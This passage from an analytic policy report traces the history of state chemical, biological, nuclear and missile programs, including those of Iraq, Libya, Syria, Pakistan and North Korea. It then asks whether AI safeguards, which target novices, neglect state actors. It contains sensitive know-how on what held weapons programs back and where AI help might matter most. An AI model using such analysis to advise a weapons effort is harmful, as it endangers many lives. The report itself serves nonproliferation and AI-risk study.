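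Foreign suppliers, many of them West German companies, contributed to both programs, but nobody has fully established how much. Eight years after inspections began, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraq's purchases (UNSCOM, 1999).

### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government started Project Coast in 1981, during its wars in southern Africa. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran it through front companies that looked like private laboratories. Cross and Carus name him among the scientific advisers who were decisive in creating such programs.

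The chemical side of the project produced large quantities of irritants for crowd control. The biological side worked on a much smaller scale and supplied poisons for covert use. Cross and Carus report that South Africa and Rhodesia used biological agents against guerrilla groups, and that this use usually went undetected. South Africa is not known to have produced a biological weapon for the battlefield.

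Project Coast's biological side did some of what its covert users asked, but by military standards it was small and had no effective weapon. Nobody seems to have pressed its biologists very hard for a battlefield weapon, so the project is poor evidence on whether missing knowledge holds programs back.

The project ended with the transition from apartheid. Cross and Carus say the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi biological programs all closed by the 1990s mainly because of regime change.

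### Syria's chemical program

Syria shows that a middling state can build a strong chemical program. Its economy was far smaller than the Soviet Union's and the program depended on imports, but the government wanted a deterrent against Israel and supported the program steadily for decades. By 2013 the arsenal was so large that removing it took an international operation.

In August 2013 a nerve agent attack in the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. In response, the UN Security Council unanimously passed a resolution calling for the rapid destruction of Syria's chemical weapons program, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2026). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that year and declared what it said was its whole program. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes that people thought inspectors had overseen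 the elimination of the declared program by 2016.

The declaration was incomplete. Syria had listed 26 sites, but the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has since received information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the program. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) adds that the experts were concerned about large quantities of possibly undeclared agents and munitions. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 is helping inspectors establish what existed. In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on faster, on-site destruction of any remnants, and the OPCW (2026) was still publishing monthly reports on Syria in March 2026.

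Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons because its leaders yielded to the threat of American air strikes. Its chemists had not hit a technical barrier, so the program was advanced by any reasonable test, even though Syria was much poorer and scientifically weaker than many countries that have never made a chemical weapon.

### What the weaker programs lacked

The next table compares the two weaker biological programs with Syria's chemical program, which had most of what they lacked. The entries are judgements based on the case histories, and those for South Africa are the least certain.

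| Requirement | Iraq, biological | South Africa, biological | Syria, chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Trained biologists, few with any weapons experience | Trained scientists who were new to weapons work | Enough to sustain production |
| Equipment | Imports and converted civilian plant | Enough for small amounts | Enough, with imports |
| Production experience | About two years at a dedicated plant | Little beyond small amounts | Many years |
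| Management | Interrupted, then slowed by extreme secrecy | Heavily dependent on one man | Stable official backing |
| Time | Cut short by war | More than ten years, so not the main limit | Decades |
| Clear military purpose | Uncertain | Covert killing, with no battlefield role | Deterrence, and later use inside Syria |

Both of the weaker programs lacked several things. Iraq's biologists had had little time to gain production experience, and secrecy made it harder to bring in outside help. In South Africa, the program's lack of purpose probably explains some of its lack of production experience, since staff who only ever have to supply small amounts do not learn to make large ones. Fixing one problem would have helped each program somewhat, but the other problems would have remained.

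The table does not include funding. Iraq's biological program was cheap by military standards, and the government could have spent ten times as much on it, since it spent that much on chemical weapons. The chemical program seems to have had a larger budget because the army wanted its weapons.

### Programs that governments suspect today

The U.S. State Department reports every year on whether other countries are keeping to arms control agreements. In the April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, the department raises biological weapons concerns about four countries but firmly asserts a current offensive program in only two of them (U.S. State Department, 2025).

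| Country | American judgement | Degree of confidence | What the country has declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive program and is violating the treaty | Firm; calls the program "highly capable" and able to deploy weapons | "Nothing new to declare" on its biodefence research |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national program and is violating the treaty | Firm that it exists and can produce agents; "probably" able to turn them into weapons for covert use | One declaration, in 1990, with nothing to report |
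| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do research for offensive purposes | Firm on intention; unknown whether leaders have ordered officials to keep a weapons option open | No biodefence program, only "some defensive studies" |
| China | Has done research with possible weapons uses, and had a program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s | Concern about current work; too little information to say whether the old program was eliminated | Declarations every year since 1989, none admitting an offensive program |

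The State Department defines a biological weapons program broadly, as any effort approved by a country's leaders to acquire, develop, modify, produce or keep agents for use as weapons. A laboratory that has never produced a working weapon can meet this definition. Russia and North Korea therefore appear under the same legal finding, although their described capabilities differ greatly. The State Department says Russia has weapons for a range of military objectives. It also says that the Russian state "absorbed, not dismantled," the Soviet program, and points to continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses as weapons.

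North Korea is harder to classify as strong or weak. The State Department dates its biological capabilities to at least the 1960s and says the country can now edit genes, but the delivery methods the department calls probable are better suited to assassination than to military use. Cross and Carus include North Korea among the few countries that have had large offensive military programs. Both descriptions could be correct, because a large program can still have few weapons that work on a battlefield.

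The State Department mentions artificial intelligence in its biological findings only for China. It judges that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, but probably can use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible biological weapons applications. This is an estimate of what China could do, and the department gives no example of a tool that has helped. It does distinguish equipment from information, though, and places China's weakness in equipment.

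The United States publishes its findings on chemical weapons in a separate report. In the edition covering 2021, it accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria of breaching the chemical treaty (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, 2022). In July 2025, it accused Russia at the OPCW of using chemical munitions in Ukraine, and noted that the OPCW had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the Ukrainian front (United States, 2025). Such tests identify the substance but do not by themselves show who fired the munition. In the same address, the United States referred to its own finding that Sudan had used chemical weapons. Sudan responded by setting up a committee to investigate.

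In February 2026, five European countries accused Russia of murdering the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a lethal chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page by FDD, a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Russia and Iran. If the accusation is right, the poisoning shows that a state can make and deliver a small amount of a very toxic substance, but it is weak evidence about whether that state can make chemical weapons for war.

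### How the accused governments reply

Russia rejects the American findings. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissing an earlier edition as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence. In June 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry also argued that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that laboratories in Ukraine had used American money for military biological work. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the ministry relied partly on a map of laboratories where researchers had studied dangerous pathogens.

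Ukraine denies this. Its Foreign Ministry says the laboratories are civilian and that American cooperation was for public health and biosafety (Butun 2026, *Ukraine denies allegations of developing biological weapons*). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports, in *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, that the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation in November 2022, and that the UN had said earlier that year that it had no data on treaty violations by Ukraine or the United States. The map does little to support Moscow's case, because public health laboratories also have to study dangerous diseases.

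North Korea's most recent public statement on the subject came in September 2026, when its Foreign Ministry warned that closer American and South Korean cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could provoke a nuclear response (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*). The ministry also accused the two allies of trying to start a nuclear and chemical conflict.

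The American reports have critics outside the accused governments. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, complained that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for its accusations. The list of countries has also grown. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) shows that the biological section covered only Russia in 2018 and added the other country profiles a year later. By the State Department's own account, China's suspected program was already decades old by then. The longer list reflects a change in what Washington chose to publish and may not reflect any new programs. Cross and Carus put the peak at ten active biological programs, in the late 1970s, and consider today's number historically low even if Iran and China belong on the list.

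### How reliable the record is

Inspectors in Iraq had more access than foreign officials have had to almost any other weapons program, and the government still misled them for years. In June 1995 UNSCOM reported that it had a "good overall picture" of Iraq's chemical and missile programs, and that the remaining uncertainties did not suggest concealment. The report, as recorded in *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, also warned that Iraq had not yet given a credible account of its biological work. Iraq had declared that its work on one nerve agent was only laboratory research. In 1996, after inspectors found evidence of much more, it admitted making 3.9 tonnes of the agent. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) adds that Iraq also admitted it had decided to hide parts of this work, and said it had secretly destroyed the product in 1991.

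The biological program was even harder to assess. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which draws on the experience of an inspector who launched the monitoring effort, describes a government hiding the program. In the late 1990s, experts from 13 Security Council members unanimously found Iraq's latest declaration incomplete and inaccurate. UNSCOM also cautioned that its accounts of Iraqi weapons started from totals declared by Iraq, which UNSCOM had not always verified, so the production figures that historians quote come partly from Iraq itself.

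The next error was an overestimate. Before the 2003 invasion, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* warned that Iraq was working on unmanned aircraft that could deliver biological agents more lethally. openDemocracy reported that after the war, American investigators found no biological weapons and no evidence of significant production after 1991. They did find undeclared laboratories under the security services, but the laboratories' purpose was still unclear.

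These two errors are connected. UNSCOM had dismantled Iraq's main chemical and biological facilities, but it had great trouble accounting for all of Iraq's past weapons, as the Arms Control Association noted in 2003. Because Iraq had lied about its past weapons, analysts tended to assume that any missing from the accounts still existed. Cross and Carus describe a more general version of this mistake, in which analysts find evidence that a government once wanted biological weapons and assume that it has wanted them ever since.

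Defectors have an equally mixed record. Two Soviet scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, revealed a biological weapons program far larger than Western governments had believed. According to Cross and Carus, a former head of the US National Intelligence Council later called the failure to assess it accurately the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. A decade later, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile biological laboratories that did not exist, and American officials used his account to argue for war. Both governments were secretive, and outsiders had little means of checking what the defectors said.

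Court files are detailed, but they cover what the trial required. South African prosecutors charged Basson with murder, fraud and drug offences, and a judge acquitted him of all charges in 2002. Scientists had already testified about the project to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, where some witnesses had reasons to shift blame. The testimony is valuable on how the front companies worked but less reliable on who ordered what, or where the money went.

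The best evidence comes mostly from programs whose governments lost a war or fell from power. Inspectors entered Iraq after a defeat, South African scientists testified after apartheid, and Syria's hidden sites are coming to light because Assad is gone. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) calls the Iraqi experience unique. Russia and North Korea have had no comparable exposure since 1992. The public evidence on North Korea is equally consistent with a mature arsenal and with a program that has had official backing for sixty years but still has very little it could use in a war.

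## The gap between strong and weak nuclear and missile programs

Nuclear programs are easier to compare than biological ones, because a nuclear test gives a fairly clear date for success. Countries that started late have generally taken longer than those that started early, and most have failed, even though the physics that was new in the 1940s is now in textbooks.

### Projects begun before and after 1970

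*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) compares the seven countries that launched a dedicated nuclear weapons project before 1970 with the ten that have launched one since. All seven early projects produced a bomb, in about seven years on average. Only three of the later ten did, and they took about 17 years. Six gave up, and Iran's case was still undecided.

This count starts when a government decides to pursue the bomb, so it excludes countries that only explored the option. It ends when the government gives up, tests a bomb successfully, or puts working weapons into service without a test. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, took most of the dates from an existing data set. He dropped Argentina, which in his view never had a weapons project, added Syria, and counted Yugoslavia as having pursued the bomb from 1974. He also dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006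 test a failure.

| Country | Project began | Outcome in Hymans's count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Gave up | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Open | 26 when he counted |
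| Syria | 2001 | Gave up | 6 |

The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If the starting date made no difference, randomly shuffling the outcomes of the sixteen settled projects would make all seven early ones successes only about once in a hundred tries. The average durations are much less reliable, because the later average comes from three countries. South Africa took five years, less than the early average, and without North Korea the later average drops from 17 years to between 11 and 12. Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable," though he notes that other lists of projects show the same trends.

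The sample is too small to show why the rate fell, since the two groups differ in several ways. Most early starters were industrial powers, while most later ones were developing countries. Hymans thinks the important difference was management. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and technicians who care about the work and cooperate with each other. In his account, the early programs gave these people a good deal of professional freedom, even under Stalin, while most later rulers relied on greed and fear. Officials then learned to avoid attention and shift blame, and programs made less progress as politicians pushed harder.

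Lack of exposure to nuclear technology explains much less of the gap. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished their programs quickly even though the field was new. Of the states that began after 1970, all but Libya and North Korea had already run a research reactor for years.

Some rival explanations fit particular countries better than mismanagement does. According to The Diplomat's *North Korea Goes Nuclear* (2019), South Korea gave way to American pressure and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, so its program's eight years are little evidence of how well its scientists worked. The treaty is a weaker explanation for the overall trend. Hymans points out that its export controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began.

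Another explanation is military force. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that Iraq, Syria and Iran failed because Israel was willing to accept the consequences of attacking them, while North Korea succeeded because South Korea would not risk a war. Iraq fits this explanation poorly, because Saddam Hussein's dedicated weapons project began after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The war over Kuwait stopped the project in 1991. Syria fits better, because Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007, before anyone could see how well the program would have done. Iran still had no bomb in June 2026, some forty years after Hymans's starting date, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 make it hard to say how much of that delay Iran caused itself. 38 North leaves open whether force has stopped Iran or only slowed it.

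### Iraq and Libya

Iraq and Libya both had oil money and spent decades trying to get a nuclear bomb, but neither succeeded. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared the two countries in her book *Unclear Physics*. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she argues that both rulers weakened their own state institutions to keep power for themselves, which left them with nobody who could plan a complicated technical project or check its progress.

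Iraq and Libya differed most in the people they could employ. In 1993, after the Gulf War, the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, though exportcontrols.info puts the number of key people at only a few hundred. Libya had so few that it hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. The Egyptians effectively went on strike during Libya's conflict with Egypt in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Libyan staff often missed work. Some disliked the commute and others had taken second jobs because the pay was so low, according to Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016). The regime could hardly dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them.

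Iraq and Libya also took opposite approaches to buying. Saddam told his scientists to use methods they could master themselves and to avoid foreign help, which might expose the project. They chose old, inefficient technologies and made slow progress by trial and error. Libya bought almost everything. Its staff left some equipment unopened for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and nobody knew how to repair what broke. The pipes of its Soviet research reactor clogged with sand because the Libyans could not filter the cooling water. Libyan scientists worked throughout the 1980s on centrifuges (machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind a bomb needs) without results.

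Neither ruler could tell how the work was going. In 1985 Saddam's leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, and Saddam then gave Kamil the nuclear program.

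Accounts differ on what Kamil then did to the program. Hymans describes a bully who set impossible deadlines. The head of the centrifuge team privately thought the first working machine would take two years but said he needed one. Kamil gave him 45 days, and a costly part cracked on its first run. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) adds that Kamil abruptly switched the program to a different enrichment method and drew foreign attention by buying on the black market. Braut-Hegghammer also describes Kamil as brutal, but writes that he never carried out his threat to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays. A reviewer of her book in The New York Review of Books had assumed that Saddam and Gaddafi would not have hesitated to shoot their physicists.

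They also disagree about how close Iraq came. Hymans notes that after ten years and $1 billion Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium, and believes the program had collapsed internally before the war. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. She believes the years of failed experiments had taught the staff enough to make good use of the German equipment that Kamil bought against Saddam's orders.

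Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans disagree about what Iraq's program could have achieved in the 1990s, which cannot be tested now. The disagreement matters for judging any kind of outside help. Braut-Hegghammer's view would mean that the program had become able to turn foreign assistance into fast progress, while Hymans's would mean that its staff were too exhausted and divided to use that assistance. Both describe Libya's program as never coming near a weapon, and Gaddafi gave it up in 2003.

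### Pakistan, North Korea and the Khan network

Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being much poorer than the two oil states. Both used foreign technology, much of which came through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who had access to centrifuge designs in the Netherlands. In the mid-1970s he stole blueprints from Urenco, a Dutch, German and British enrichment company. Within a few years Pakistan had bought equipment from a range of suppliers and set up a secret enrichment plant. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes the American effort to stop this as half-hearted because Washington had other Cold War priorities. Foreign tolerance therefore contributed to Pakistan's success, along with the country's own ability.

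The stolen plans were less useful than one might expect. According to Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the designers' tacit knowledge, such as the reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to follow Khan's plans and took six years to arrive at its eventual design. Montgomery compares this with an average of two years for countries that developed simple machines themselves. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the stolen design was more ambitious, but a government that needed only enough uranium for a few bombs may have had little need for such a machine.

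Khan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. He said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the "infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how" to use what he sold them. Libya bought every item in his catalogue, Hymans writes, and when inspectors arrived after 2003 they found much of it still in packing crates. Intelligence agencies also learned what to look for, because Khan's customers all needed the same parts. By 2000 American and British officials knew about the shipments to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory until it was intercepted at sea.

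Montgomery concludes that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall. This is easy to believe of Libya, which had no working laboratories and so had little progress to lose, but more doubtful of Iran. Khan's technology gave Iran a starting point for an enrichment program that other governments later went to war over, although the design was poor and Iran could not test a new type of centrifuge until 2009.

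North Korea got much more out of the same supplier. It chose the better of Khan's designs and quickly began making the parts at home, probably by 2009. But Khan's help did not materially speed up its first test in 2006, which used plutonium rather than enriched uranium. In Good Authority's *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (2018), Braut-Hegghammer traces the country's ability to absorb foreign technology to the 1960s, when China cut its support and North Korea had to develop its own nuclear capacity. Its engineers therefore had decades of practice by the time Khan's machines arrived.

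She also credits Kim Jong Un, who gave scientists better food and housing, spared them from his purges and tolerated failed tests. This may well explain the later progress on missiles, but it cannot explain the first bomb, because he took power only in late 2011, after the nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009. North Korea built its first bomb under his father, who ran a harsh dictatorship and had frozen part of the program for years under an agreement with Washington. The case is consistent with only a weaker form of Hymans's theory, in which bad management can delay a determined government for a very long time without necessarily stopping it.

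### Simple centrifuges and what they imply

Libya could not run centrifuges even with the plans and the parts in hand. Kemp (2014), however, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, studied the history of about twenty centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. The tools that early programs needed were state of the art in the 1950s, but he argues that ordinary industry had moved well past them by the 1980s.

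One of Kemp's cases is a US project, begun around 1960, to learn how easily others could develop centrifuges. The Atomic Energy Commission paid a company, Union Carbide, to develop a centrifuge and run a group of them together, and a team of no more than 15 people did so within 15 months. But the team worked for an experienced nuclear contractor and drew on a Soviet design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had just reproduced at an American university. The project shows how small a good team could be, but it is much weaker evidence about what a poorly trained team could do alone.

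Union Carbide's analysts also estimated how long other countries would need, and in 1964 they calculated how much some knowledge of American work would help.

| Type of country | Examples from the 1960 study | Without knowledge of American work | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | About 9 years | About 7 years |
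| Non-industrial | Egypt, Cuba | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, if it also had foreign advisers and imported equipment |

These untested forecasts are an early attempt to measure uplift at different levels of ability. In these forecasts, information saves the most time for the countries with the most industry, and information alone does nothing for a country with no industry. The intermediate countries, which are the closest match for a struggling program with some laboratories and trained staff, save about two years.

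If Kemp is right that most governments could develop a simple centrifuge, then most of those without a bomb have decided against one. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons. Something other than missing blueprints must then explain the programs that failed, and Kemp's explanation is much the same as Hymans's and Braut-Hegghammer's. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that a state still has to know how to run a research and development program, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not.

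The main objection is that the countries of most concern had foreign help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit foreign procurement. But a government in a hurry may buy something it could have made. Montgomery thinks some of these governments looked for shortcuts because they had little confidence in their own industry, and that the shortcuts slowed them down.

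A more serious problem is that Kemp's evidence comes mostly from reasonably capable states, because countries that start a centrifuge program tend to have engineers to staff it. The governments that would most need to match his two-year average may be unable to do so.

### Fissile material and the skills around it

All these programs spent most of their effort on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Producing it is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A government can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, and both require an industrial plant that runs reliably for a long time. Of the seventeen countries in Hymans's count, only India began with separated fissile material readily available.

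Outsiders also have the best chance of detecting a secret program when it is producing fissile material. Enrichment and plutonium extraction usually need large facilities or give off detectable emissions, while final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that inspectors have concentrated on the material for this reason. However, Kemp and the early American studies both found that a small centrifuge plant would be difficult to detect.

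Computer models can reduce the work of planning reactors and enrichment facilities, though they can't replace the facilities themselves. Allison and Herzog note that simulation can increasingly replace calculations and design checks that once needed many people or full-scale tests. This would help a program more if it already has nuclear material or a credible way of getting it. It could also let a program avoid some tests that other countries would notice.

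A government can have the nuclear material and still lack engineers who can make a weapon work. American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea had one or two working bombs by the 1990s, because they estimated how much plutonium it had and assumed that making the weapon was easy. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, fizzled, and Hymans counts the 2009 test as its first success, though only a minimal one.

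Written information helps people who have the expertise to use it. Soviet spies stole American documents during the Second World War, and Soviet scientists used them in their early nuclear experiments. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes the spread of such explicit knowledge as extraordinarily helpful to several national programs since then. The Soviet Union, which had a strong community of physicists, finished its bomb in four years, while Libya never finished one despite receiving far more hardware sixty years later.

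### Missiles

Missiles have spread more easily than nuclear weapons, partly because governments sell them whole. Around 1980 Egypt passed Soviet-made Scud missiles to North Korea, which produced its own version, possibly with help from Soviet engineers. North Korea sold missiles to Iran during the Iran-Iraq War and later helped Iran make them. Pakistan's Ghauri missile, first tested in 1998, was based on a North Korean design. Each buyer could start with a working missile, often with foreign engineers to explain it.

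Suppliers sometimes served more than one kind of program. Machines that shape metal precisely enough for missiles are often useful for centrifuges, and vice versa. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, Iraq bought part of the German company H+H Metalform in 1987, and the company provided equipment, components and on-site expertise for both Iraq's missiles and its centrifuges.

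Governments also pass missiles to armed groups. UN investigators concluded that missiles the Houthis fired at Saudi Arabia from 2017 contained parts of Iranian origin, though Iran denied supplying them. A sponsor that sends parts and advisers spares the group most of the development work, including years of failed launches. The group may learn to assemble and fire the missile without learning to design a better one.

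Strong missile programs differ from weak ones in guidance and testing. A country with some industry can copy a short-range rocket, but making one that flies much further and lands near its target is far harder. Iraq modified its Scuds for longer range, and in 1991 many broke apart on the way down or missed by kilometres. North Korea could afford repeated launches, and its leader accepted failures. Most of its 2016 tests of one medium-range missile failed, but by the end of 2017 it had tested an intercontinental missile.

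Those launches also show outsiders how a program is doing. Montgomery notes that independent analysts have readily identified North Korean launch sites and distinguished failed launches from successful ones. A government that wants to hide its missile work has to test less, so it learns more slowly. Guidance involves much software and calculation, so technical advice may help more there than with fissile material, but engineers still have to fly the missile to check their calculations.

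## The case that states gain little and lie beyond safeguards

People who leave states out of their planning for AI and weapons usually argue either that states gain little from an AI model or that a company cannot withhold what they do gain. On the first view, a state already has experts, secret records and laboratories. On the second, a government can find similar help elsewhere.

The claims that states gain little from AI assistance and that safeguards cannot stop them often appear together, but they have different consequences. If states gain little, a company can safely concentrate on other users. But if they gain a great deal and the company cannot stop them, that would be a reason to worry about states more, because the company is building something that helps weapons programs and that it cannot take back.

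### Why a state might gain little

Companies rarely say outright that states would gain little from AI assistance, though a threshold that covers only novices may imply it. Anthropic came closest in a September 2026 report on misuse of its models. It wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It had therefore aimed its safeguards mostly at keeping novices from recreating known biological weapons.

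The claim that states gain little from AI is strong for a program like the Soviet one. Its specialists had made the weapons before and knew which published methods failed. Its files held the results of decades of secret tests, which no company could have put into a model's training data. Its laboratories could run experiments to settle questions that a model could not answer reliably. Anthropic expects AI to help less with nuclear and radiological weapons because limited access to materials holds those programs back more than missing knowledge does.

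In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors make novel weapons. It evidently counted governments among these actors, because it cited the State Department's findings as credible evidence of secret programs. Specialists who questioned the model over two days found it useful for summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but it did not reliably offer new biological insights and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. In a separate trial, scientists with doctorates tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their answers contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic treats 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the ability it was testing for.

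These results suggest that the model added little, but the small-gain claim's explanation, that experts already have the skills they need, doesn't fit the virus trial. The scientists there could not already do the task, and they fell short because they and the model together did not know enough. A state with similar staff would therefore have plenty to gain from a better model. A model's weakness limits those gains only until someone trains a stronger one, whereas an expert's existing skill would be a reason to expect small gains even then.

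Anthropic had made the clearest claim that sophisticated users gain little from AI, but it has since stopped relying on that claim for its best models. In September it wrote that the evidence on today's models is "no longer certain," because they can assist with a range of complex research tasks. It released recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with stronger restrictions on dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic describes the restrictions as a precaution, and its uncertainty does not prove that the models help experts.

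### Why companies put novices first

Even someone who thinks states could gain a lot may want companies to deal with novices first. Anthropic points out that people with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and that a capable model might give them the abilities of experts. Biological attacks are hard to defend against and may come without warning. By comparison, a novel weapon would cause a catastrophe only if a well-resourced actor tried to develop it in breach of international agreements, the attempt succeeded, and the weapon was then released. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

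Deterrence strengthens the case for this order of priorities. Other governments can retaliate against a state's territory, economy and leaders, while a lone attacker who expects to die has little to lose. Suspected state programs are also few enough for intelligence agencies to watch each one closely, which they cannot do with every biology student.

The priority argument depends on deterrence making states very reluctant to use the weapons they build, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 novices attempt an attack over ten years, and a model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 0.1 expected attacks. Suppose also that five struggling state programs exist, and the model raises each one's chance of getting a working weapon by ten percentage points. That adds 0.5 expected weapons. If a government that has the weapon has a 5% chance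 of using it, the model adds 0.025 expected attacks by states, a quarter of the figure for novices. If the chance is 20%, the two figures are equal. The calculation treats every attack as equally deadly.

The record of non-state groups should also temper the argument. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Bergen (2026) recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after the attacks of September 2001. Bergen thinks officials might have been more sceptical about al-Qaeda if they had known the history of such groups better. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, which released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it had hoped. Aum had money, trained scientists and its own premises, so it was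 more like a small, struggling program than a lone novice.

We can't infer from past failures how novices would do with a much better adviser, which is the possibility that worries companies. But the research on that possibility covers a narrow range of attackers. Anthropic cites *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), for its view that AI could make biological attacks more likely. GovAI analyzes only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and says that misuse by states needs separate analysis.

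Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, think this narrow focus has itself become a danger. They describe how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and he told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson welcome the attention that followed, but argue that concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and organised groups under-examined. Making a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from making a virus, so testing whether AI helps with one is a poor guide to whether it helps with the other. They also warn that AI could help people get around export controls, which is a larger concern with governments trying to buy restricted goods than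 with most novices.

### Programs that these arguments leave out

The small-gain claim lists three assets, and struggling programs usually lack two of them.

| Asset | Advanced program | Struggling program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | People who have made the weapon | Trained scientists, few or none of whom have made it |
| Secret records | Results from its own tests and production | Few results of its own, perhaps with bought or stolen documents |
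| Laboratories | Working laboratories and plants | Often working laboratories, sometimes with idle equipment |

Iraq's biological program and Libya's nuclear program were both short of experienced people. Stolen records are a partial substitute at best, as Pakistan found with A. Q. Khan's centrifuge plans. Laboratories are the one asset many struggling programs have, but they are a reason to expect a larger gain from AI assistance, because laboratory staff can test an answer that a novice could only read.

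Secrecy also weakens the assumption that a state can call on its best people. A government may have excellent chemists at its universities and still keep them out of a weapons program for fear of leaks. The program's baseline is the skill of the people it employs, who may be much less capable than the country's scientists as a whole.

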